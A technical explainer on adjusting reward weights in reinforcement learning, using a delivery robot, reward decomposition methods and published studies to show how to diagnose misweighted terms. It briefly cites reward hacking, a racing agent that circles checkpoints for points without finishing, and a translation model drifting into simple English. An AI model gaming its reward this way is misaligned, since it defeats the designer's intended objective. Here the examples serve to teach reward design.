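# Adjusting reward weights after an explanation: how it is done and how it goes wrong

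## Weighted rewards and what it means to overweight a term

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from experience which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the designer's code computes after every action. It is often a sum of several quantities, such as progress, safety and energy use, each multiplied by a weight. If the agent does something the designer did not want, an explanation of its behaviour may trace the problem to one of these quantities. The designer can then change that quantity's weight and retrain the agent. How well this works depends first on what the weight controls, which is hard to judge from its size.

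### A delivery robot

A small wheeled robot carries parcels across a town. Once a second it receives a description of its situation, called the state, which gives its position, its battery charge and the distance to the nearest pedestrian. It responds with an action, such as a speed and a heading. Its policy, usually written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training changes this rule. A policy may fix one action for each state. It may instead give each action a probability, as Saulières (2026) describes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*.

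Each action brings a reward, but training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the discounted sum of the rewards that the agent collects over an episode, which here is one delivery trip:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward after 100 seconds counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Because streets are unpredictable, the same policy produces different returns on different days. The goal of training is therefore to find the policy with the highest expected return, J(π).

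### The return as a weighted sum

Suppose the robot's reward has four parts, or reward terms: metres gained towards the address, a payment when the customer takes the parcel, a penalty for passing within half a metre of a pedestrian, and a penalty for energy used. Writing rᵢ for a term and wᵢ for its weight, the reward in state s for action a is

R(s, a) = w₁r₁(s, a) + w₂r₂(s, a) + w₃r₃(s, a) + w₄r₄(s, a), or R = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ for short.

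Penalties are terms with negative values, so all the weights stay positive. Some language models are also trained with rewards of this form. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives one such reward as a line of code, with a weight of 1.00 on a correct answer, one other bonus, and penalties for cost, redundancy and actions.

Now define the term total Fᵢ(π) as the expected discounted sum of one unweighted term under a given policy. The weights are constants and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the weights can move outside:

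J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ] = Σᵢ wᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗrᵢ] = Σᵢ wᵢFᵢ(π).

A policy's expected return is the weighted sum of its term totals. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) proves the same identity for the predicted return of a single action. This single-action version is the basis of reward decomposition, which explains decisions term by term. The paper also points out that the identity is less restrictive than it looks, because only the sum has to be linear and each term can be any function of the state, including a nonlinear one.

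For a fixed policy, a developer can use the identity to calculate the return under any set of weights without running the robot again. But retraining with new weights leads to a new policy with new term totals. MacGlashan and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, because the predictions describe only the policy the agent has learned, and changing the weights in the formula does not show what the agent will do after training on them.

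The identity also shows that weights have meaning only relative to one another. Multiplying all four by ten multiplies every policy's return by ten, which does not change the policies' ranking. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) explain geometrically that only the direction of the weight vector matters, so a reward with n terms has n − 1 free choices. Halving the energy weight therefore produces the same ranking as doubling the other three.

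### Why a weight's size does not show its influence

In a made-up example, the robot can cross a crowded market square or take a quiet street over a hill. Either route takes 200 seconds, and γ is 0.99. A term's contribution is its total multiplied by its weight.

| Reward term | Weight | Total, square | Total, hill | Contribution, square | Contribution, hill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress (1 per metre) | 1 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
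| Delivery (1 at handover) | 100 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Close passes (−1 each) | 5 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Energy (−1 per watt-hour) | 2 | −4.0 | −8.0 | −8.0 | −16.0 |
| Expected return | | | | 86.1 | 83.1 |

Delivery has a hundred times the weight of progress but contributes less than a sixth as much, partly because the agent receives the progress reward every second and the delivery reward only once. Even without a discount, progress would add up to 200 and delivery to 100. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, attribute many failures to people misjudging what small rewards add up to, and give the example of a racing agent that circles through checkpoints for points and never finishes the race. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025),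 a study of simulated arm movements, notes the same accumulation in a tracking task, where the agent could earn the bonus many times in one trial.

The discount accounts for the rest, because the handover comes in the last second, when a reward is multiplied by 0.135, while much of the progress comes early. If γ is raised to 0.999, delivery contributes 82 and progress 181, without any change to the weights. This matters because the discount is often not part of what the designer wants. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) leave it out of the task when they judge rewards for trips with a definite end, although nearly all the driving papers they reviewed used one to help the learning algorithm.

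Units can be just as misleading. If the robot's software reported energy in joules instead of watt-hours, the energy numbers would be 3,600 times as large, and a weight of about 0.00056 would have the same effect as a weight of 2 does now. In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe a vacuuming robot whose reward mixes square feet of floor, kilowatt-hours of power and newton-metres of motor effort. They argue that a designer who knows cleaning matters most still needs to know the scale of each term to choose the weights.

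A term's contribution to the return also differs from its influence on a decision, which is how much the decision would change if the term were absent. In the table, progress and delivery make up nearly all of the positive return, but they are identical on both routes and so cancel in the comparison. The hill is 5 points better for fewer close passes and the square is 8 points better for saved energy, so the robot crosses the square because of the energy term, which has a weight of 2. Progress and delivery could matter a great deal to another decision, such as whether to set out at all. A term's influence therefore depends as much on how far the agent's actions can change the term as on its weight. MacGlashan and colleagues give an example of a three-term reward in which one term has a large value but little influence, because the agent receives most of that value whichever action it takes.

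The learning algorithm can further distort how much each reward influences training. A common method for language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) show that when developers simply add several rewards together, the one that varies most from answer to answer dominates the training signal. For two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, their formula gives correlations with the signal of about 0.20 and 0.98. They then trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Readability was weighted no more heavily than accuracy, but in one of the three models it rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In a sample translation,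 the model answered in simple English instead of Japanese. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a similar imbalance between a voting score that runs from 0 to 1 and a confidence score on a different scale. When the two were combined naively, the confidence score dominated the updates to the model by roughly a factor of ten.

So changing a weight may have no visible effect. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The length reward was much easier to earn. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a set of competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. That share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. The range of weights that made no difference was even wider in one task from the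 arm-movement study, where any bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 gave perfect accuracy as long as the reward included no penalty for effort. With such a penalty, the results became sensitive to the balance between the weights, and too large an effort weight made the agent fail the task.

The robot's choice of route shows how such plateaus can arise. With the other weights fixed, the robot goes through the square whenever the energy weight is above 1.25. A developer who cuts the weight from 2 to 1.5 will see no difference on this trip and may wrongly conclude that the energy term did not affect the route.

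### What counts as overweighted

The table doesn't show whether an energy weight of 2 is too high. At these weights, one close pass lowers the reward as much as using 2.5 watt-hours. Taking the hill to avoid one uses an extra 4, so the robot passes close to the pedestrian. An operator in a town with many frail residents might gladly use 10 watt-hours to avoid a close pass, while one whose robots keep stopping in the road with flat batteries might think 2.5 is about right. Both would read the same true explanation, that energy decided the route.

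A term is overweighted when its weight makes the agent trade away more of the other terms than the designer intended. Overweighting is judged against the intended objective, which the written reward only approximates. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat this objective as unobservable and call a written reward misspecified when the policy that is best for it falls short of the best achievable on the intended objective. In the simplest case, the intended objective is itself a weighted sum of the same terms, with weights wᵢ*. Term i can then be overweighted against term j only if wᵢ/wⱼ is larger than wᵢ*/wⱼ*. For the first operator, the intended ratio of the energy weight to the close-pass weight is 0.1, and the actual ratio is 0.4.

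To count as overweighting, an excessive ratio must also change what the agent does. With an energy weight of 1, twice what the first operator intends, the robot would still take the hill, and no one would be worse off on this trip.

A reward is not necessarily faulty because one term sometimes outweighs another. Knox and colleagues discuss a car whose reward counts both fuel use and collisions. Saving fuel could discourage the burst of acceleration that avoids a crash, but they argue that this should hardly ever happen if fuel use is weighted correctly, since avoiding the crash is worth so much more. The correct weight depends on what people care about, which the designer has to supply from outside the reward. Knox and colleagues did so when they compared two imaginary drives, one in which the car stays parked and one in which it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine published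 driving rewards that allowed the comparison gave the crash the higher return. The formulas alone are enough to compute those returns, but calling the result an error also requires the premise that staying parked is better than crashing.

An accurate explanation can show that the energy term tipped the decision, but not that this was wrong. A developer who concludes that the term has too much weight because it drove the behaviour has added a judgement that is not in the explanation.

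### Where the explanation enters

Designers usually choose their weights in a cycle that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe. They draft a reward, train an agent on it, watch what it does, and edit the reward to remove the unwanted incentive. All eight author teams who described their process to Knox and colleagues worked roughly this way. The step from watching to editing is the weak point, because a developer who sees the robot squeezing through the market knows that something is wrong but not what to edit. The cause may not be in the reward at all. MacGlashan and colleagues list other possible causes, including a state that lacks necessary information, too little exploration during training, and a neural network too small for the task.

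Explanations belong in that gap. Saulières sorts them by what they explain: a single action, a sequence of actions, or the policy as a whole. For the robot these might account for the turn into the square, for one complete trip, or for a general preference for flat ground. Any of them may narrow the search to one term, and if the developer then changes the relative weights of the existing terms and nothing else, the edit is a reweighting. The work proceeds in this order:

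1. Read the explanation. Find out which reward term drives the unwanted behaviour, and check that the explanation is accurate.
2. Decide whether a weight is at fault. Reweighting suits a reward that has the right terms with the wrong relative weights, a fault known as misweighting. A missing term or a badly measured one can produce the same behaviour and needs a different correction.
3. Choose the new weight, which means deciding how much of one term the agent should give up for how much of another.
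4. Apply the weight by training the existing agent further or by starting afresh, and work out which guarantees about the old agent no longer hold.
5. Test the changed agent against the intended objective. A higher score on the edited reward is not enough, since that reward may be wrong in its turn.

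## Finding which reward term drives a decision

Most learning algorithms add up the reward terms before the agent learns from them. The trained delivery robot then predicts a return of 86.1 for the square and 83.1 for the hill, and a reader can't tell from these totals that energy made the difference. Reward decomposition keeps the terms separate, so the agent learns a prediction for each one. Saulières counts ten works that explain an agent's actions by the rewards it is seeking, and eight of them use this method. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) set out the form that several later methods build on.

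### One prediction per term

The agents in that paper learn a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. A component value, Q_c(s, a), is the part of that return that comes from reward term c, and the component values add up to the whole:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

Juozapaitis and colleagues treat each weight as part of its term, so this sum has no separate weights. The agent's goal is unchanged because it still chooses the action with the highest total.

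Splitting a reward into its terms requires code that reports each term separately. Many reward functions already compute their terms one by one. The reward for OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2, for example, had more than ten terms, including kills, deaths and net worth. If the code returns only a total, a language model may be able to rewrite it. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the Python code of a reward function and prompts it to return a version with named components. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* that any reward function can be split in infinitely many ways. But a developer who intends to adjust weights needs one component per weight, because a component that mixes two weighted terms can't show which weight to change.

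### How the agent learns component values

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives r_c from term c and arrives in state s′. It then moves its old prediction a fraction α of the way towards a new estimate, which combines the reward it has just received with the discounted prediction for what comes next:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q_c(s, a) + α[r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′)].

The formula uses a next action, a′. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three algorithms that differ only in how they choose a′. This choice determines which policy's behaviour the component values describe.

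| Algorithm | Next action a′ in the update | What the component values describe |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best action for term c alone | A different imaginary agent for each term |
| drSARSA | The action the agent takes next, random exploration included | The agent as it explores during training |
| drQ | The action with the highest sum over all terms | The agent that acts on the sum |

Van Seijen and colleagues designed HRA, the Hybrid Reward Architecture, to speed up learning. A value that depends on one term is often simpler to learn than one that depends on all of them. In one of their tests an agent had to collect five fruits from ten possible places in a grid. With a separate component for each place, it did clearly better than a standard agent with the same network. The drawback is that each component value assumes the agent will pursue only that term from the next step on. The sum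 is then usually too high, because the best outcomes for each term separately add up to at least as much as the best compromise:

Σ_c max_a Q_c(s, a) ≥ max_a Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that acting on this sum does not generally give an optimal policy. They also tried a version in which every component value is calculated for the same policy, which moves at random. Those values add up correctly, and this version performed best in the fruit task. But because the values assume random movement, they don't show what rewards to expect from the trained agent's own decisions.

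Juozapaitis and colleagues show how HRA can mislead in a small grid called Cliffworld. Reaching a treasure, a monster or a cliff ends the episode, but collecting gold does not. In one cell the agent is directly below a treasure and should move up, but the HRA agent moves right, hits the wall, and stays in that cell until the episode runs out. Its component values include an extra gold reward for each of the three moves that keep the episode going.

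For example, using rough numbers, moving up brings a treasure worth 15 and ends the episode, so the gold value of that move is 0. After bumping into the wall, the agent could still take the treasure one step later, which is worth 0.99 × 15 = 14.85, or walk to the gold, which is worth perhaps 9. These values add up to 23.85, which is more than 15, so the agent bumps into the wall. But the treasure value is calculated as if the agent goes up next, and the gold value as if it walks away. The comparison is the same at every step, so the agent keeps bumping into the wall and does neither.

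A developer who trusted these values would blame the gold term and would have to cut its weight to less than 2% of its original size before the agent moved up. The weight was not the problem, since the agents trained with the other two rules learned the best policy from the same rewards.

The drSARSA algorithm extends SARSA, a standard method that learns from the action the agent takes next. During training some of those actions are random, because the agent has to explore. Juozapaitis and colleagues reduced the share of random actions from 90% to 10% and kept it there. Beside a cliff with four possible moves, a 10% rate gives a 2.5% chance per step of walking off by accident. The cliff value includes that risk, although the finished agent no longer explores and would not fall. Reducing exploration further does not solve the problem, because an explanation compares the chosen action with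 a rejected one, and the agent learns the value of a rejected action only by trying it. In Cliffworld, drSARSA's values still came close to the true ones.

In drQ (decomposed reward Q-learning), the agent finds the action with the highest total value in the next state, a⁺ = argmax Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′), and uses it to update every component. The component values therefore all move towards those of the single policy the agent will follow after training. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted the rule from work on cooperating agents by treating each reward term as an agent. RD², a later method that *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares with HRA, picks the next action in the same way.

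### When the component values are reliable

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, under the standard conditions for Q-learning, every Q_c(s, a) in drQ converges with probability 1 to the component value of that action under the optimal policy. The agent must update every state-action pair infinitely often, and the learning rates must satisfy Σα = ∞ and Σα² < ∞, so they shrink, but not too fast. Earlier proofs already covered the total across components. They rely on each update being a contraction, roughly a step that brings the estimates closer to the right answer, but drQ's component updates do not appear to be contractions early in learning. The new proof shows that they become contractions after a finite number of updates.

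The theorem covers only the tabular case, in which the agent stores a separate number for every combination of state, action and term. It also applies only at the end of training, so a half-trained agent's component values may be wrong. If two policies tie for the highest return, they can divide that total differently among the terms, so the explanation can depend on which policy the agent learns.

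For larger problems the paper uses drDQN, which applies the drQ update to neural networks and lacks this guarantee. In Cliffworld, Juozapaitis and colleagues calculated the true component values and found that drDQN's average error fell almost to zero, while HRA's stayed large. Few real tasks are small enough for that calculation, so a developer needs checks that take less computation.

A term that only ever subtracts reward should never have a positive component value, so a positive one is an error. Juozapaitis and colleagues found huge positive values for such penalties in an HRA agent. They traced them to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network, which had produced small positive errors early in training that the updates then amplified. MacGlashan and colleagues saw the crash value of a simulated spacecraft oscillate around zero and added a constraint that kept it negative. The constraint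 did not improve the agent's learning, but it made the agent's predictions easier to interpret.

Another check compares each component value with the rewards the agent later collects. In the same simulation, MacGlashan and colleagues noticed that the predicted landing reward stayed flat after touchdown while the actual return did not. The simulator gives that reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations do not change in the meantime. The prediction clearly improved when the observations included how long the agent had been motionless.

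### Comparing two actions

Once the component values pass such checks, the developer can ask why the agent preferred one action to another. Juozapaitis and colleagues answer with a reward difference explanation, which subtracts the component values of the rejected action a₂ from those of the chosen action a₁:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

A positive difference is a reason for a₁ and a negative one is a reason against it. When a reward has many terms, a minimal sufficient explanation shortens the list to a positive set and a negative set. The positive set is the smallest set of positive differences that adds up to more than the disadvantage d, which is the total size of all the negative differences. The negative set shows why every member of the positive set is needed. If v is the sum of the positive set without its smallest member, the negative set is the smallest set of negative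 differences whose total size is more than v.

In a hypothetical example from Lunar Lander, a standard simulation of landing a spacecraft on a pad, the agent fires its main engine when it could have drifted.

| Reward term | Difference, fire minus drift | Change to this weight alone that reverses the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | +6 | Multiply by less than 1/2 |
| Distance to pad | +4 | Multiply by less than 1/4 |
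| Crash | +1 | None |
| Fuel | −7 | Multiply by more than 10/7 |
| Angle | −1 | Multiply by more than 4 |

Firing wins by 11 − 8 = 3. Velocity alone does not outweigh the disadvantage of 8, but velocity and distance together do, with 10, so the positive set is {velocity, distance}. Removing distance, the smaller of the two, leaves 6. Fuel alone exceeds that, so the negative set is {fuel}. The agent fired because slowing down and getting closer to the pad were together worth more than the fuel, and slowing down alone would not have been enough.

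As long as the policy stays the same, multiplying a term's weight by k also multiplies its component value by k. The last column uses this to give the k at which the preference reverses. If the chosen action wins by Δ in total, this is k = 1 − Δ/Δ_c. For fuel, k = 1 + 3/7 ≈ 1.43. The delivery robot prefers the square by 3 points and saves 8 points of energy there, so k = 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. Its energy weight is 2, so it changes route at a weight of 2 × 0.625 = 1.25.

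The column also shows that a minimal sufficient explanation is not a list of the weights that could change the decision. Angle is in neither set, yet a large enough increase in its weight would reverse the decision. Crash favours firing, but the agent would fire even if its weight were zero.

These multipliers hold for one state, and only while the component values stay fixed. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) does this kind of recalculation on a trained model of football play. With weights of 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2, the highest-valued action in one situation is a move backward and to the right. Raising the last weight to 1.0 changes this to a move forward and to the right. The paper presents this as a sensitivity analysis, not a new estimate under a changed reward. Retraining would also change the component values, and might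 move the point where the preference reverses.

### Shaping rewards in Lunar Lander

In the Lunar Lander experiments, a safe landing earned 100 points, a crash lost 100, and firing the engines incurred a fuel penalty. To speed up learning, the reward also included shaping rewards for staying upright, approaching the pad, slowing down and touching the ground with the spacecraft's legs. The agents that Juozapaitis and colleagues trained with drDQN and the neural version of drSARSA learned to land safely and consistently. Yet the shaping rewards drove almost all of their decisions, and the landing outcome had hardly any effect. In a typical state near the pad, where the researchers expected crash prevention to matter most, the shaping rewards for velocity and distance dominated the minimal sufficient explanation for firing the main engine.

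MacGlashan and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different measure. Their agent controlled its engines with continuous values, so it had no short list of alternative actions to compare. They measured each term's influence by how much the next small improvement to the action would change if the term were absent:

Iᵢ = λ‖∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ‖.

Here Q₋ᵢ is the total without term i, λ is a step size, and each gradient ∇ gives the change in action that raises the total fastest. The two totals differ only by wᵢQᵢ, so the influence equals λwᵢ‖∇Qᵢ‖. A term has a large influence if its weight is large and its component value changes steeply with the action. On average over ten training runs, the shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence throughout training, and MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that the agent may rely on them too much. But influence is never negative, so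 it shows how strongly a term affects the action, not in which direction. A developer deciding whether to raise or lower a weight also needs the signed differences.

These results don't prove that the shaping weights were too high. A component value describes what happens if the agent takes one action and then returns to its usual policy. A competent agent that misses one engine burn can often correct the mistake a moment later and land anyway. The landing and crash values are then nearly the same for both actions, so the shaping rewards determine the choice. Landing can appear unimportant here because the agent is good at it. The results are still a useful warning, because an agent that steers by shaping rewards may keep following them when they lead away from a safe landing.

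### Values before and after weighting

If the weight is already part of the component value, a developer can't tell whether a term is powerful because of its weight or because the agent's actions affect it strongly. MacGlashan and colleagues avoid this by keeping the weights outside the component values. *BEERL* (Terra, Inam and Fersman, 2022) uses the same separation to explain decisions at two levels. Its name stands for "both ends explanations", which connect the agent's inputs with its reward terms. The network learns unweighted component values, and the weights are applied afterwards. Keeping the weights out of the network also helps with training, since large weights can push its outputs into the thousands and make learning unstable.

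One of their test tasks is cartpole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. Terra and colleagues gave a weight of 0.2 to keeping the cart near the centre and 0.8 to keeping the pole upright. They report these average component values:

| Action | Cart position, unweighted | Pole angle, unweighted | Cart position × 0.2 | Pole angle × 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
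| Push left | 91.2091 | 85.0668 | 18.2418 | 68.0535 |
| Push right | 90.9843 | 85.0973 | 18.1969 | 68.0780 |
| Left minus right | +0.2248 | −0.0305 | +0.0450 | −0.0245 |

The last row is the difference between the two rows above it. The paper prints a range of 0.1248 for the unweighted cart position, which does not match its rows.

After weighting, the cart position influences the agent's choices more than the pole angle does, even though its value is only 18.2 and the pole angle's is about 68.1. The agent receives nearly all of the pole angle's value whichever way it pushes. That value differs between the two actions by 0.0245, while the cart position's differs by 0.0450, almost twice as much. Before weighting, the cart position's difference was about seven times the pole angle's, so the weights favour the pole angle, but not enough to make its difference the larger one.

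These figures are averages over states, so they can't show which term decides a particular push. To balance a pole, the agent must push left in some states and right in others. A term that strongly favours left in half the states and right in the other half could have an average difference close to zero.

Weighting can change which reward term separates the actions most, as it does in Lunar Lander with a version of the reward that Terra and colleagues rebuilt. Before weighting, the penalty for firing the side engines separates the four possible actions most, with a gap of 1.47 between the highest and lowest averages over states. Its weight of only 0.03 reduces that gap to 0.04, the smallest of any term. After weighting, velocity has the largest gap, about 30, compared with 27 for position, although position's value is four times as large as velocity's.

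Terra and colleagues also used their method to correct a controller that sets the tilt of mobile-network antennas. Reward decomposition is still used for that task. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026), the antenna agents learn separate values for signal coverage (weighted 0.6) and signal quality (weighted 0.4).

### Estimating component values after training

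The methods above all change how the agent learns. A developer who already has a trained agent, or cannot risk making it worse, can estimate its component values without changing the agent. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) does this for agents that control computer networks. One sets the speed at which a computer sends data over the internet. Another chooses the picture quality for each few seconds of a streamed video, and its reward is a weighted sum of picture quality, a penalty for changes in quality and a penalty for stalling.

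CrystalBox runs the trained agent, without changing it, in a simulator that replays recorded network conditions. For each action, it adds up the discounted rewards that follow, separately for each reward term. A second neural network then learns to predict these sums from the state and the action. Some runs start with an exploratory action so the predictions also cover actions the agent would not normally take.

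Patel and colleagues tested the predictions by running the agents on network recordings kept out of training. CrystalBox had a lower error than two methods that average over simulated futures, for all three reward terms in both tasks and for both chosen and rejected actions. It also answered in under 10 milliseconds, while the other methods took 50 to 250. The true component values are unknown in these tasks, so the comparison measures agreement with further runs of the same agent. Training the agent and the predictor together worked less well. Weighting the agent's training more heavily made the predictions worse, while weighting the predictor's more heavily made the agent worse without improving the predictions.

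Patel and colleagues then used the method to help choose a weight for stalling. A streaming agent with a stalling weight of 100 kept lowering the picture quality even when conditions looked good. For each of these decisions, they compared each reward term's predicted return if the agent lowered the quality with its predicted return if the quality stayed the same, and identified the term with the largest difference. This was most often stalling, which suggested that its weight was too high. With weights of 25 and 10, the agent lowered the quality less often in such states, and stalling was less often the main reason. The comparison does not show how much more often the video stalled at the lower weights, which an operator would need to know before choosing a weight.

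CrystalBox works best when rewards arrive at every step, as they do in these networks. When rewards are rare, like the delivery robot's reward at handover, the totals vary so much between runs that the predictor may need far more data. A more basic limit is that the agent does not use CrystalBox's predictions to choose its actions. A drQ agent picks the action with the highest sum of component values, so the differences between those values fully explain its choice. CrystalBox only predicts what an action will lead to, so if a badly trained agent chooses an action with a lower predicted total, the differences between the predictions will not explain why.

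### Surrogate models and feature attribution

Many popular explanation tools do not use the reward. Some train a simple surrogate model, such as a small decision tree, to imitate the agent's choices. Others use feature attribution, which scores how much each input affected a decision. LIME, for example, makes many small changes to the state, records how the agent responds, and fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the states closest to the original. SHAP is more common in reinforcement learning. It approximates Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a result among its contributors.

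A surrogate can give a readable summary of what an agent does. But in their 2022 survey, Milani, Topin and colleagues caution that the summary describes the surrogate, which only approximates the original policy. The surrogate also learns only from the situations in its training examples, so it may be wrong about new ones.

Even a perfect surrogate would reveal little about the reward weights, because many different weights can produce the same behaviour. The delivery robot takes the square at any energy weight above 1.25, so a surrogate trained on that choice would be the same whether the weight was 1.3 or 20.

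Feature attribution has a related problem because it identifies inputs, not reward terms. If LIME shows that the robot's battery charge affected its route, the reason could be the energy penalty, or it could be that a flat battery would prevent the delivery, and each reason involves a different weight. Patel and colleagues had this problem with two nearly identical states in which the streaming agent made different choices. LIME gave the same main inputs for both states and both actions, which were recent transmission times, the sizes of recent pieces of video, and the amount of video already loaded. The component values explained the difference, because the agent's predicted stalling penalty for high quality was substantial in one state and absent in the other.

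Attribution is more useful for finding inputs that an agent ignores. If the distance to the nearest pedestrian has no effect on any of the robot's decisions, the developer should look for a fault in the inputs or the training before raising the penalty for close passes. Terra and colleagues make the technique more informative by applying it to each component value instead of to the final choice. In one Lunar Lander decision, four links from inputs to the position and velocity reward terms were enough to explain why the agent fired its right engine.

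Milani and colleagues think even reward decomposition needs further steps before anyone can act on it. They propose tracing each component value back to the training experiences that shaped it, so that a developer could see which experiences to remove.

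## Deciding whether a weight is at fault

Even if an explanation correctly identifies the energy term as the reason the delivery robot went through the market square, the energy weight could still be right. The robot would make the same choice if it had hardly tried the hill in training, or if its sensors missed half of the pedestrians. A new weight would at best hide these faults, so the developer should rule them out first.

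### Faults that look like a wrong weight

The table lists seven other faults that could produce the same behaviour, with a test for each.

| Fault | How it could send the robot through the square | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing term | The reward has no term for startling people from more than half a metre away | List the complaints about the behaviour and check that each one lowers some term |
| Term that measures the wrong thing | The sensors miss people in wheelchairs, so passing close to them costs nothing | Compare the recorded term with a person's count on the same trips |
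| Scaling error | The software reports energy in joules, but the developer chose the weight for watt-hours | Print every raw term total, with its unit, for a trip with known values |
| Shaping reward | A bonus for flat ground, added to speed up training, tips the balance | Score both routes again without the bonus |
| Poor exploration | The robot hardly ever tried the hill during training | Count its visits to the hill, then start some training trips there |
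| Badly learned component value | The robot predicts 12 watt-hours for the hill, which really takes 8 | Send the robot over the hill many times and compare the totals with the prediction |
| Simulator bug | Simulated pedestrians always step aside | Replay recorded street trips in the simulator and compare the term totals |

Several of these faults are common in published work. Knox and colleagues wrote eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 papers on autonomous driving. They were confident that 13 of the papers used shaping rewards, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The designers of one simulated racing car admitted that the car missed the best line partly because their reward kept it in the centre of the track. If a designer values a term only because it helps training, there is no correct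 trade-off for its weight to represent. The designer should remove the term or replace it with a form of shaping that does not change which policy is best.

Missing terms are harder to spot, because an explanation by reward term includes only the terms that exist. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car that earns reward for progress but loses none for an uncomfortable ride. The car may accelerate and brake hard, and an explanation would correctly give progress as the reason. They also warn about overlapping terms. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, damage to the car counts twice, even if each weight looks reasonable alone.

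### Scoring a better trajectory

A more general test requires an example of what the agent should have done. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) calls it the Optimization Verification test and illustrates it with a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off. Suppose a human pilot lands more smoothly and safely than the trained agent. The developer calculates the total reward R for each flight's trajectory (the sequence of states and actions) under the current reward function.

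- If R(human) > R(agent), the reward ranks the flights correctly, but the learning algorithm did not find the better one. The developer should work on the learning algorithm.
- If R(human) ≤ R(agent), the reward gives the worse flight at least as high a score. The developer should work on the reward.

The human flight does not have to be the best possible one, as long as it is better than the agent's.

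An operator who wants the robot to avoid crowds can use the hill route as the reference. With an energy weight of 2, the hill scores 83.1 and the square 86.1, so the reward is at fault. With a weight of 1, the hill would score 91.1 and the square 90.1. If the robot still drove through the square, the problem would be in its learning, and cutting the energy weight further would be the wrong fix.

Ng recommends running the test on every recorded error and counting how many come from the scoring function and how many from the search algorithm. If 95% come from the scoring function, even a perfect search algorithm would remove only about 5% of the errors. In a machine-learning lecture at Stanford, he said people very often try one optimisation algorithm after another when the problem is the objective.

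The comparison can be misleading. A single trip may score well by luck, so the developer should average scores over many trips on each route. A person driving the reference trip may also react to something the robot's sensors do not report. The reference trip then scores higher, but more training will not help until the robot has that input.

The discount can reverse the result too. Suppose the robot could avoid a close pass by waiting ten seconds before it sets off. With γ = 0.99, the delay multiplies all later rewards by about 0.904 and takes roughly 9.6 points off progress and delivery. This exceeds the 5-point penalty for a close pass, so the delayed trip scores lower. Without the discount, waiting loses no points and the delayed trip scores higher. The developer should therefore score both trips with and without the discount before concluding that a weight is at fault.

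A faulty simulator can make both scores wrong. In the Stanford lecture, Ng lists the simulator, the cost function and the learning algorithm as possible reasons why a helicopter trained in simulation flies worse than a human pilot. If the robot behaves well in the simulator and badly in the street, the developer should check the simulator before changing the reward.

### Whether any weights would reverse the order

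When the reference scores lower, the reward is wrong, but the weights may not be. To find out, subtract the agent's unweighted total for each term from the reference's:

dᵢ = Fᵢ(reference) − Fᵢ(agent).

The reference scores higher when Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ > 0. On the robot's trip, the two routes are equal on progress and delivery, but the hill route has 1 fewer close pass and uses 4 more watt-hours. The reference therefore scores higher only if w₃ > 4w₄, where w₃ is the close-pass weight and w₄ is the energy weight. The current weights, w₃ = 5 and w₄ = 2, don't meet this condition. Raising w₃ above 8 or cutting w₄ below 1.25 would meet it.

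Positive weights can reverse the order only if at least one difference is positive, in which case a large enough weight on that term will do it. Suppose the people in the square use wheelchairs and the sensors miss them. The recorded close passes are then equal on both routes, and the only remaining difference is the hill's extra energy. Even an energy weight of zero would only produce a tie, so the developer has to repair the sensors or the term.

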